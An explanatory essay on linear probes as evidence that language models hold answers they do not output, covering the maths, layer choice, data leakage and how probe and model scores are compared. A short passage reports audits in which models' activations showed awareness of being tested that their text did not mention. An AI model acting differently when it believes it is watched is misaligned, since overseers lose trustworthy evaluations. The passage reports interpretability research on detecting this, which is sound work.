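# Linear probes as evidence of hidden knowledge: what it shows when a probe is more accurate than the network's own answers

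## What a linear probe is and what the gap is taken to show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether it can identify some property from them, such as a word's part of speech or a review's sentiment. The network stays fixed during this training. In work on hidden knowledge, the property is the correct answer to a question the network has just received. The probe sometimes gets more answers right than the network does, and many researchers read that gap as evidence that the network holds an answer it does not give, or cannot yet give.

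### From text to an answer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two things at every token position: an attention module brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron) transforms the result. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer like this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

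$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

A hidden state is the vector $h_\ell$ at one layer and one token position. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 2,560 numbers. A 20-token prompt therefore produces 640 hidden states, and a researcher can copy out any of them.

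The model computes the next token directly from only one of these, the last layer's hidden state $h$ at the last position. The readout, a matrix with one row $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, gives each token a score called a logit, the dot product $z_v = h \cdot w_v$. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model then emits a token, either the most likely one or a random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

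He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, use the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to show what can go wrong at this last step. The right continuation is "are", because the subject is "keys", but the nearer noun is singular and pulls towards "is". Which of the two words scores higher depends on a single number, the logit margin:

$$m = z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}} = h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

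If $m$ is positive, "are" wins. So on a two-way question the readout is itself a linear classifier of the final hidden state.

### The probe

For a yes-or-no property, a probe has the same form as the readout. It computes $w \cdot h + b$ from a hidden state and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples. The probe differs from the readout mostly in where its weights come from. The readout learned its weights by predicting the next token, for the entire vocabulary, over all of pretraining. The probe learns from perhaps a thousand examples of one task, and it can take its hidden states from a middle layer that the readout never uses directly. Given these differences, it is not very surprising that a probe is sometimes more accurate.

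The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and they were not looking for hidden knowledge at all. They worked mainly with image classifiers and wanted to know what each layer contributes. At layer $k$ they fitted

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

to the same labels that the network had learned to predict, and blocked any influence of the probe on the network. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probe's error on validation images fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last, and it fell at nearly every step in between. Deeper layers make the classes more linearly separable: a flat boundary in the space of hidden states divides them better.

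This result is odd because each layer computes its output from the layer below, so no layer can contain information about the picture that the layer below lacked. (By the data processing inequality, if $X \to Y \to Z$, then $Z$ carries no more information about $X$ than $Y$ does.) Alain and Bengio answer that the layers change the form of the information. A hexadecimal dump of a photograph of a lion contains the same information as the photograph, but a person reading it would not recognize the lion.

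If a question's text determines its answer, the answer is in principle already in the text before any layer has run, so saying that the hidden state contains it is true but uninformative. The claim worth testing is that a specified, simple kind of classifier can read the answer from the hidden state on examples it has not seen. Even this is easier to satisfy than it sounds. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained handwritten-digit classifier, the error fell from 8% to 2% through layers with random weights.

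Researchers in language processing had started similar experiments a little earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces them to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Belinkov also points out that people described a classifier's success loosely, as showing the "quality" or "readability" of the representations or how the network did its job, often without defining what they meant. "The network knows the answer" is a similarly loose description.

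### The inference and where it can break

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give a clear example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did, and the other half had a single change of meaning that made them no longer follow. The model answered YES every time, so its behavioural accuracy, the share of items on which its emitted answer is correct, was exactly 50%. A logistic-regression probe on the hidden states of layer 18, tested only on proof structures absent from its training data, classified 89.8% of the same items correctly. The probe–behaviour gap is the difference between the two accuracies, here 39.8 percentage points.

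They also report the probe's AUROC, 0.964. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item (here a valid conclusion) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. It depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the cut-off between yes and no. A badly placed cut-off can therefore make accuracy poor even when the order is perfect.

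From results of this shape, the argument for hidden knowledge runs as follows.

1. A linear probe reads the correct answer from the network's hidden states, on items outside the probe's training set.
2. On the same items, the network's own answers are wrong, or no better than chance.
3. So the network "knows" the answer and fails to say it.

Step 2 can be true simply because of how the trials were selected. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that picked the right candidate 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the network had output the wrong one. Because the researchers selected only trials the network had failed, its behavioural accuracy on them was zero, and the gap would be just as wide for a network that rarely failed.

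The bigger problem is the inference in step 3, which goes from measured accuracies to the claim that the network "knows" the answer. That claim is an interpretation, and it requires several other things to be true. One is that the probe reads the answer from the network rather than working it out itself. A linear probe on Qwen3.5-4B has 2,561 adjustable numbers and is trained on correct answers that the network never received. With enough adjustable numbers and too few examples, a probe can fit patterns that have little to do with what the network computed.

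A probe may also rely on features of the input that correlate with the answer. For example, false statements in the test set might tend to be longer or contain more negations, and the hidden states might only reflect that. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which tries to predict from hidden states whether a model's answer will be correct, reports a version of this problem. Early in the model's reasoning, the hidden states added little across questions after controlling for question difficulty, though they still helped distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

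The gap also depends on how the outputs are scored. In the YES-only model, the logit margin for YES over NO was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887), but an offset of nearly five standard deviations put every margin on the YES side of zero. In a larger model of the same family, Villuri and colleagues found that 113 of 1,200 free-form responses contained neither YES nor NO. A scorer who marks those as errors is measuring the model's ability to follow an answer format as well as its ability to do logic.

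Finally, the network may not use the signal. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information, which earlier layers computed and no later layer uses. A probe will still find it. Whether the network knows something that has no effect on what it does depends partly on what "know" means, but a reader of step 3 would normally assume that the answer was being passed toward the output and was lost before it got there.

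### Decodable, expressed and used

The word "knowledge" can refer to three separate properties of information in a network. Information is decodable if a stated kind of probe can read it from hidden states on held-out items. It is expressed if it appears in the network's own outputs. It is used if changing it inside the network changes the output.

The keys and cabinet example, with invented values, shows how what a probe can decode may differ from what the network does. Suppose the final hidden state has three entries, and is (1, 1, 1) for a plural subject and (−1, −1, 1) for a singular one. The first two entries both encode the subject's grammatical number, and the third is constant. A probe that uses only the first entry is always right, so grammatical number is decodable. The network's choice between "are" and "is" depends on the row difference $d = w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ in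 its readout. Here are three possible readouts, on a test set with equally many plural and singular subjects.

| Row difference $d$ | Margin, plural subject | Margin, singular subject | Words emitted | Behavioural accuracy | AUROC of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | is, is | 50% | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.1, −0.5) | −0.4 | −0.6 | is, is | 50% | 1 |
| (0, 0.8, −0.5) | +0.3 | −1.3 | are, is | 100% | 1 |

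With the readout (0, 0, −0.5), number is decodable, but the outputs carry no information about it. With (0, 0.1, −0.5), the emitted word is still always "is", but the margin is higher for plural subjects. Number then affects the scores but not the words, and researchers differ on whether that counts as expressing it. Villuri and colleagues define expression by the emitted answer, while He and colleagues call information "natively expressed" when the network's readout gives the correct word the higher score. Anyone who says that a network does not express something therefore has to say which output they looked at.

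With weights (0, 0.8, −0.5), the network is right every time, and the probe–behaviour gap closes. If we flip the first entry for a plural subject from 1 to −1, the margin stays at +0.3 and the network still outputs "are". If we flip the second entry instead, the margin drops to −1.3 and the output changes to "is". The network therefore uses the second entry, while the probe was reading the first, a copy that has no effect on the answer. So information can be decodable and expressed even when the network doesn't use the particular signal the probe found, and only changing something inside the network, as causal tests do, would reveal this.

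The first half of this example has a real counterpart. He et al. took a hidden state for the cabinet prompt from Pythia-1B, an open model with public checkpoints (copies saved during training). At step 1,000, roughly one per cent of the way through pretraining, the model's own readout scored "is" above "are". When applied to the same hidden state, the readout from the end of training scored "are" higher.

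### Three meanings of "before"

People often say that a network holds an answer "before it can produce it", and they do not always mean the same thing.

Some writers use "before" even when the answer never appears in the outputs, although the word suggests that it will appear later, and it may never do so. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that for 9% of questions, a probe ranked the right answer first although none of 1,000 sampled responses contained it.

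Others mean that the network outputs the answer later in training. The cabinet prompt is an example, and studies that compare the probe with the outputs across checkpoints look for more. Anyone can check the later outputs, but they don't show whether the hidden states improved in the meantime or the readout became able to use what they already contained. He and colleagues argue that work which dates a capability by the outputs alone confuses the two.

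The remaining sense is later in the same response. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on the last token before that reasoning starts. Across five models and four tasks with two possible answers, the probes predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in most cases. They did worst on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where written reasoning helped the models most. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar result for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, where a somewhat more complex probe beat chance while the model was still processing the question.

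These findings are not quite evidence of hidden knowledge, because Cox and colleagues' probes predict the answer the network will go on to give, right or wrong. Such a probe could be perfectly accurate on a network that is always mistaken. It would show that the network's answer is settled early, but there would be no probe–behaviour gap.

Even "commitment" may be too strong a word for what a probe finds. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested a small trained classifier on Qwen3.5-4B just before the model wrote the name of a wrong candidate while reasoning its way to the right one. The classifier recovered the name about to appear 96.6% of the time, and the final answer 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. The result is not general, since the final answer was easier to recover than the upcoming name with another model, task and classifier. Still,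 a probe applied partway through a model's reasoning may be picking up the next few words.

### Why it matters

Most tests of language models score their outputs. If a model can hold an answer that its outputs do not show, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a small change in prompt or training might reveal it. Gekhman and colleagues say that developers might make models more accurate by getting them to output more of what they already store, but that stored information nobody knew about, including information never meant for release, might also appear in outputs by itself.

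The other use is to find what a model represents but does not say. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into sentences. The reasoning is similar to that for linear probes, though the tool is not one. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its text did not mention that.

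In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal evidence tying awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that the report gives almost no information about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in which direction or by how much. Finding the awareness in the activations does not show how the model uses it.

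## Training the probe

The probe's accuracy, and therefore the probe–behaviour gap, depends on choices the researcher makes before and during training. The basic procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the items and label them, for example 1,000 statements about cities, each marked true or false.
2. Run the network on every item.
3. Store the hidden state at one layer and one token position, the same for every item. For Qwen3.5-4B this gives a table of 1,000 rows and 2,560 columns.
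4. Split the rows into a training set and a test set, and standardise each column.
5. Fit the probe's weights to the training rows.
6. Score the probe on the test rows.

The labels in step 1 are easy to get wrong. If the model writes its own answers, someone has to decide which are correct, and the simplest method is to look for an exact match with a reference answer. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that exact matching would have recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers in their data, depending on the question type, so they used another language model as a judge. Villuri and colleagues found the opposite error. Counting shared keywords marked 15.7% of one model's written conclusions as correct, while strict judging marked 5.5% as correct. Keyword overlap depends partly on a text's length and format, so a probe trained on such labels can score well by detecting those features.

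The label also limits what a probe can be evidence of. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect them. The probes had an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups. But the same probes were at chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the inserted error would make the model's final answer wrong.

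### The loss

Standardising puts every dimension on the same scale. For item $i$ and dimension $j$,

$$x_{ij} = \frac{h_{ij} - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension over the training items only. Including the test items would let a little information about them into the training.

The probe gives item $i$ the probability $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i + b)$ of having label 1, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

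$$J(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part is the average log loss over the $n$ training items. The label $y_i$ is 1 or 0, so one of the two logarithms is multiplied by zero for each item. An item's loss is 0.11 if the probe gives its true label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the total. The second part, the L2 penalty, adds up the squares of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that sum is weighted. The penalty leaves out $b$, which only sets the cut-off.

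Without the penalty there is often no best probe at all. If some $w$ and $b$ classify every training item correctly, doubling both makes every probability more extreme in the right direction, which lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. The penalty stops this. It is also the reason for standardising first: a dimension whose values are in the hundredths would otherwise need an enormous, and therefore expensive, weight to matter as much as one whose values are in the hundreds. (Many papers report $C$ instead of $\lambda$. It is the inverse, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty.)

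### Logistic regression and the difference of means

There is a simpler linear probe that needs no fitting. Average the hidden states of the true items, average those of the false items, and subtract:

$$\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The score of a new item is $\delta \cdot h$. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this mass-mean probing and explain why logistic regression can find a different direction. Suppose the hidden states also vary along a second feature that is unrelated to truth but whose direction isn't at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression's direction tilts away from the second feature to reduce its interference. If the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then with unlimited data logistic regression's direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

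Here is an invented case in two dimensions. True and false statements differ by $\delta = (2, 0)$ on average, an unrelated feature moves the hidden state along $(1, 1)$, and the resulting covariance within each class is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ points along $(5, -4)$. The second dimension has the same average for true and false statements, so the difference of means gives zero weight to it. Logistic regression gives it a large negative weight, because the second dimension measures the unrelated feature and subtracting it removes noise from the first. The difference of means classifies 67% of items correctly, and the direction $(5, -4)$ classifies 77% correctly.

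So the two methods find similar directions when the classes are far apart or the other features don't interfere, and different directions when the classes overlap and another feature causes much of the overlap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper on changing model behaviour by adding vectors to hidden states, measured the cosine similarity between the two directions (1 means identical). It was 0.98 or more for compassion in two models and 0.94 for honesty in a Llama model, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model whose classes overlapped more. The similarity in the invented example is 0.78.

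The tilt helps only while the interference stays the same. If the unrelated feature is constant in a new dataset, subtracting the second dimension only adds noise. This may partly explain a result in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). When the training data included examples from the test datasets, logistic regression averaged 79.1% accuracy and the difference of means averaged 71.6%. On kinds of task absent from training, the difference of means did slightly better than logistic regression, 70.5% to 69.2%, and in another model it led by five percentage points.

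Logistic regression is the natural choice for showing that an answer is decodable, since it is usually more accurate than the difference of means on held-out items of the same kind. It is less reliable for finding the direction the network uses. Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states for false statements along the difference of means from their city data, which moved the model's true-or-false output 77% of the way to its output for true statements. Shifting them along the logistic direction moved it 13% of the way. In the 70B model, the two directions had almost equal effects (58% and 55%).

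### Which token

The hidden state at each position in a language model depends only on the text up to that point, so the state at the last token of a question is the same whichever answer the model then samples. A probe trained on that state may detect which of two fixed options is right, or whether the model tends to get such questions right, but it cannot distinguish a correct sampled answer from an incorrect one.

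Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes at different token positions to detect errors in models' free-form answers. One position was the last token of the answer itself, such as the end of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the answer itself. For mathematics problems, the figures were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92. A researcher who probed only the end of the response would have greatly underestimated how much information the hidden states contained about the model's errors.

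The answer token has a drawback too, because its hidden state also represents the answer's own words. Marks and Tegmark found that the hidden states at the last word of a statement sometimes clustered by that word, with statements ending in "China" in one group whether they were true or not. They used the hidden states at the full stop after the statement instead.

If every prompt ends with the same token, the hidden state at that token is identical for all items at layer 0, before any attention. A probe trained on it must therefore have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This is an easy check to run, and any other value would mean that the labels had leaked in somewhere. Goel and colleagues report 0.5 for all their models, and Villuri and colleagues report it for their two larger ones. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens, a common alternative, makes this check impossible because the average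 includes the words that differ between items.

A probe's failure at one position is only weak evidence that it would fail at others. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied models that feed some of their own vectors back in as input before answering a question about an image. In their baseline model, a logistic probe recovered the answer 69.1% of the time from the hidden state that produces it, but 32.5% of the time from the last vector fed back.

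### Which layer

The best layer is usually between the middle of the network and shortly before the end. Gekhman and colleagues found that probe scores rose until about layer 11 or 12 of 32 and then stayed nearly flat, with a tiny drop in the last layers. In Goel and colleagues' models, the best layer was between 39% and 64% of the way through the network. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), whose probes predict whether a model's program will work before the model writes it, also reports a decline over the last layers. It suggests that these layers are used more for predicting the next token.

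The choice of layer also affects how to interpret a gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. If the probe reads the final hidden state at the position where the model answers, it uses the same vector as the model's readout, so any difference comes from the weights or the cut-off. If the probe reads a middle layer, the gap may also arise because later layers lost or overwrote the answer.

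### Items, penalty strength and class balance

A probe with 2,561 adjustable numbers can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 2,561 training items, unless the hidden states happen to line up in some special way. Training accuracy is therefore close to meaningless. In one experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the probe classified 99.9% of its training examples correctly but 64.0% of the test examples.

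The variety of a probe's training data seems to matter more than the amount. Halving the training set from 2,000 questions to 1,000 made little difference to Gekhman and colleagues' probe. Liu and colleagues trained on up to 41 datasets at once and found that about 10 items from each did almost as well as 800. But when they trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 82.3% on new items from that set and 54.4% on eight other datasets.

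To set the penalty, researchers usually try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the best accuracy on training items set aside for this purpose. If the penalty is too weak, the probe can fit chance patterns in the training set. A very strong penalty moves the logistic direction toward the difference of means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a similar shift for the covariance-adjusted direction, $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$. In the two-dimensional example, this direction moves from $(5, -4)$ at $\lambda = 0$ to $(9, -4)$ at $\lambda = 4$, and approaches $(1, 0)$ as $\lambda$ grows.

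Weakening the penalty may change a probe's direction while hardly changing its accuracy. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that a logistic probe's training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 at four settings, from a strong penalty to none, while the features it weighted most heavily changed a great deal. An analysis that depends on the probe's direction therefore needs a reason for its choice of penalty. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), unpenalised least-squares probes, which predict a number instead of a class, learned directions in which the hidden states barely vary. These probes decoded well, but changing the hidden states along those directions did almost nothing to the model's output.

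Class imbalance is a more ordinary problem. Among the answers that Gekhman and colleagues sampled, wrong ones outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so a probe that labelled every answer wrong would have been 98% accurate. They trained on one right and one wrong answer per question, so the same strategy would be only 50% accurate in training. But the resulting cut-off suits a population with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Under the logistic model, changing the ratio of wrong to right answers from 1:1 to 60:1 leaves $w$ unchanged and lowers the best $b$ by $\ln 60$, or about 4.1. A probe with the old $b$ would classify far too many answers as right, although its AUROC would be unchanged, much like the model in the previous section that always answered YES.

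### Keeping facts out of the probe

Splitting the items randomly into training and test sets isn't enough if the training items contain facts that help with the test items. Suppose the training set includes "Who is Ada married to?" with the answer "Ben", and the test set includes "Who is Ben married to?" The probe could get the test item right because it learned in training that the two names go together, even if the network never stored that fact. If one novelist is the right answer for ten books in the training set, the probe may also give that name a higher score for an eleventh.

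Gekhman and colleagues split their data to rule out memorisation. Each question comes from a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a book, "written by" and the author's name. No subject in the training set is also a subject in the test set, and the same holds for objects. For marriages, where the subject and object are both people, they also removed any training subject who was an object in the test set, and vice versa. A later section covers control tasks, which test for memorisation more directly.

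For reasoning problems, a probe should be tested on structures that were not in its training data. Villuri and colleagues' logic problems consist of 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. A random split would put a proof about software in the training set and the same proof about medicine in the test set, so they trained on 29 structures, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. Goel and colleagues faced a similar risk because their 1,400 worked problems were derived from 500 originals. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split changed their AUROC by at most 0.003, so the overlap was harmless in that case. They also trained on four kinds of arithmetic error and tested on a fifth, and the AUROC remained above 0.91 for every model and error type.

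Related items also carry less information than the same number of independent items. Villuri and colleagues have 40 items for each structure. If the errors within a structure had a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of the accuracy would be $1 + 39 \times 0.05 = 2.95$ times as large as for independent items, and the standard error would be 1.7 times as large. They therefore computed confidence intervals by resampling whole structures.

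### Training on questions the model can answer

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answers correctly, even though they were looking for knowledge that it fails to express. They argue that if researchers simply label the model's own answers as right or wrong, the right ones come mostly from questions it knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. A probe can then score well by detecting whether the model knows the topic, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Researchers could make up the wrong answers instead, but the model often assigns invented answers a low probability, so the probe may learn probability instead of correctness.

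They therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it always took the most likely next token (its greedy answer). They used this answer as the positive example and sampled a wrong answer to the same question, at high randomness, as the negative example. They did not test whether the alternatives would have done worse.

The method has a similar weakness. Every positive example is the answer the model would have given anyway, and the negatives are answers it is less likely to give, so a probe could again separate the two classes by probability. But a probe that had learned only this would score the model's usual wrong answer higher on the questions where hidden knowledge might exist, which would narrow the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's.

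The signal may also differ on questions the model doesn't know. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, trained probes to detect wrong answers, then stopped all later tokens from attending to the question's key words. The probe's prediction flipped for some items but barely changed for others, even when the researchers deleted the question and left only the answer. The items that flipped tended to involve better-known people and things, and the models answered them correctly more often. A probe trained on known questions probably learns mostly the signal that depends on the question, and may do worse on obscure facts, where that signal is rarer. I think that loss is acceptable if the aim is to find knowledge, because a signal that remains after the question is deleted is poor evidence that the model knows the answer.

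### How picking the best layer inflates the score

Most studies train a probe at every layer and report the most accurate one. If the researcher chooses that probe by its accuracy on the test items, the reported accuracy is too high, even when no layer contains the information the probe is meant to find.

Take 200 test items, half true and half false, and a useless probe that guesses. Its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of

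$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. Now take 32 layers with equally useless probes whose errors are independent. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer would score about $50 + 2.07 \times 3.5 \approx 57\%$. The chance that at least one layer passes a one-sided 5% significance test is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. The network's own answers get no such search. If they were also at chance, the result would be a probe–behaviour gap of seven points made entirely of luck.

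Real layers give less than this because they are far from independent. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives, so neighbouring hidden states are similar, and probes on them tend to get the same items wrong. If the correlation between any two layers' scores were 0.9, the expected excess would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - 0.9} = 0.32$, and the best useless layer would score about 52%. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that the top three candidate layers in each model differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, the paper's measure, so there is little to gain from choosing among them.

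The remedy is nested cross-validation. The researcher sets aside one fifth of the items and uses cross-validation within the other four fifths to find the best combination of layer and penalty strength. The researcher then refits the probe with that combination on all four fifths and scores it once on the items set aside. This is repeated for each fifth, and the scores are averaged. Because the test items play no part in the choice, a useless layer that did well by chance in the inner comparison has an expected test accuracy of 50%. The chosen layer may differ between folds. In *Code Correctness*, the most common choice was selected in only 16 of 50 splits.

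In language models, the measured bias is often small. Villuri and colleagues' nested and ordinary estimates agreed to within 0.001, and their procedure selected layer 18 in all 30 folds for their smallest model. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found an average inflation of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

The inflation from choosing a layer on test data can be much larger elsewhere. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), on networks that classify recordings of brain activity, reports that choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had seemed to beat the output layer turned out to be worse. Some of the drop in scores may come from choosing a poor layer on the validation data, and not only from removing the luck of choosing on test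 data.

Cross-validation also complicates the significance test. The simple standard error assumes one fixed probe and a separate test set, but in cross-validation each item helps train the probes that score the others. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) notes that this widens the spread of scores that chance alone produces. To account for this, the paper runs the whole pipeline on random noise in place of hidden states and counts how often the pipeline reports a signal.

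## Scoring the probe and the model's answers by the same rule

Nested cross-validation keeps luck from inflating the probe's score. But researchers often score the network's answers by a different rule, which can create a gap between the two scores even if the probe and the outputs contain the same information.

### How mismatched scoring creates a gap

Suppose a model knows the answers to 30% of a set of questions and can only guess at the rest. If it has to write each answer itself, blind guesses almost never succeed, so its accuracy is about 30%. A probe with exactly the same knowledge that only has to choose between one right and one wrong answer gets the 30% right plus half of the remainder, or 65%. With $c$ options and a known share $k$,

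$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{c}$$

The 35-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the two tasks.

Scoring the probe and the model's answers with different metrics has a similar effect. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 short patient cases, of which 144 described a medical hazard. They report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output. This is the AUROC of a linear probe (98.2%) minus the sensitivity of the model's replies, meaning the share of hazards the model flagged (65 of 144, or 45.1%). Sensitivity ignores the harmless cases, so a model that flagged every case would score 100%.

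The replies were also right about 84.4% of the harmless cases, which makes their overall accuracy 70%. To compare them with the probe, we need their AUROC. For yes-or-no answers, with ties counted as half, this is the average of the accuracy on hazards and the accuracy on harmless cases, (45.1 + 84.4)/2, or 64.8%. The gap is therefore 33 points. This comparison still favors the probe, because its score carries a degree of confidence and a yes or no doesn't. Some of the remaining gap may come from the cases themselves. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages, so a probe that detected only where a case came from would have an AUROC of 83%.

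In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. In their abstract, they contrast 84% for the internal encoding of rare facts with 54% for the model's behaviour. The 84% is the average probability that a linear probe gave to correct answers, so a probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same score. The 54% is accuracy on four-option questions. Ye and colleagues warn that the absolute values are not directly comparable, and they rely on rankings instead.

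The same study contains a fairer comparison. Another classifier of hidden states scored all four options and picked the highest. It was right 75.7% of the time, against 53.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model's answers. With this classifier, the gap is 22 points for that model and 17 and 11 points for the two larger ones. The scoring rules still differ, because the classifier always takes its top option, while the model's accuracy is an average over eleven answers, one of them its top option and ten sampled from its probabilities. A model that always gave the right option a probability of 60% would score about 64% by this rule, even though its top option was always right.

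There is a more worrying number in the study. On 524 questions about events after the models' cut-off date, the classifier scored 52.9% and the 7-billion-parameter model 32.9%. That is a 20-point gap, and stored facts about those events can't explain it. The wording of the options may have given something away. Ye and colleagues had also kept only questions that their models always got wrong in an open-ended version, which lowers the model's score but not necessarily the classifier's. (On a second set of 220 recent questions, the gap was under one point.)

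Replies that a scorer cannot parse are a more mundane source of error. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% when they counted the 113 replies without a YES or NO as mistakes, well below the 93.2% of the smaller Qwen3-4B. On the replies that did contain an answer, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7%. When they ignored the text and took whichever of the two words had the higher logit, Qwen3-8B scored higher than Qwen3-4B, 94.3% to 92.3%. A probe always gives an answer, so comparing it with the free-form score would credit it with almost nine points for that alone.

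### Same items, same candidates, same metric

The probe and the model's answers should be scored on the same items, with the same candidate answers and the same metric. For multiple-choice questions, this means taking the option with the highest logit as the model's answer and the option with the highest probe score as the probe's. Leaving out unparseable replies is acceptable only if the same items are left out of the probe's score, and even then the remaining items may be the easy ones.

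Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) come close to this in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained linear probes to pick the right option and compared the probes' accuracy with the model's own on the same questions. Some of their results follow, with the probe's gain in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Probe's gain | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Probe's gain |
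|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU STEM (science exams) | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |

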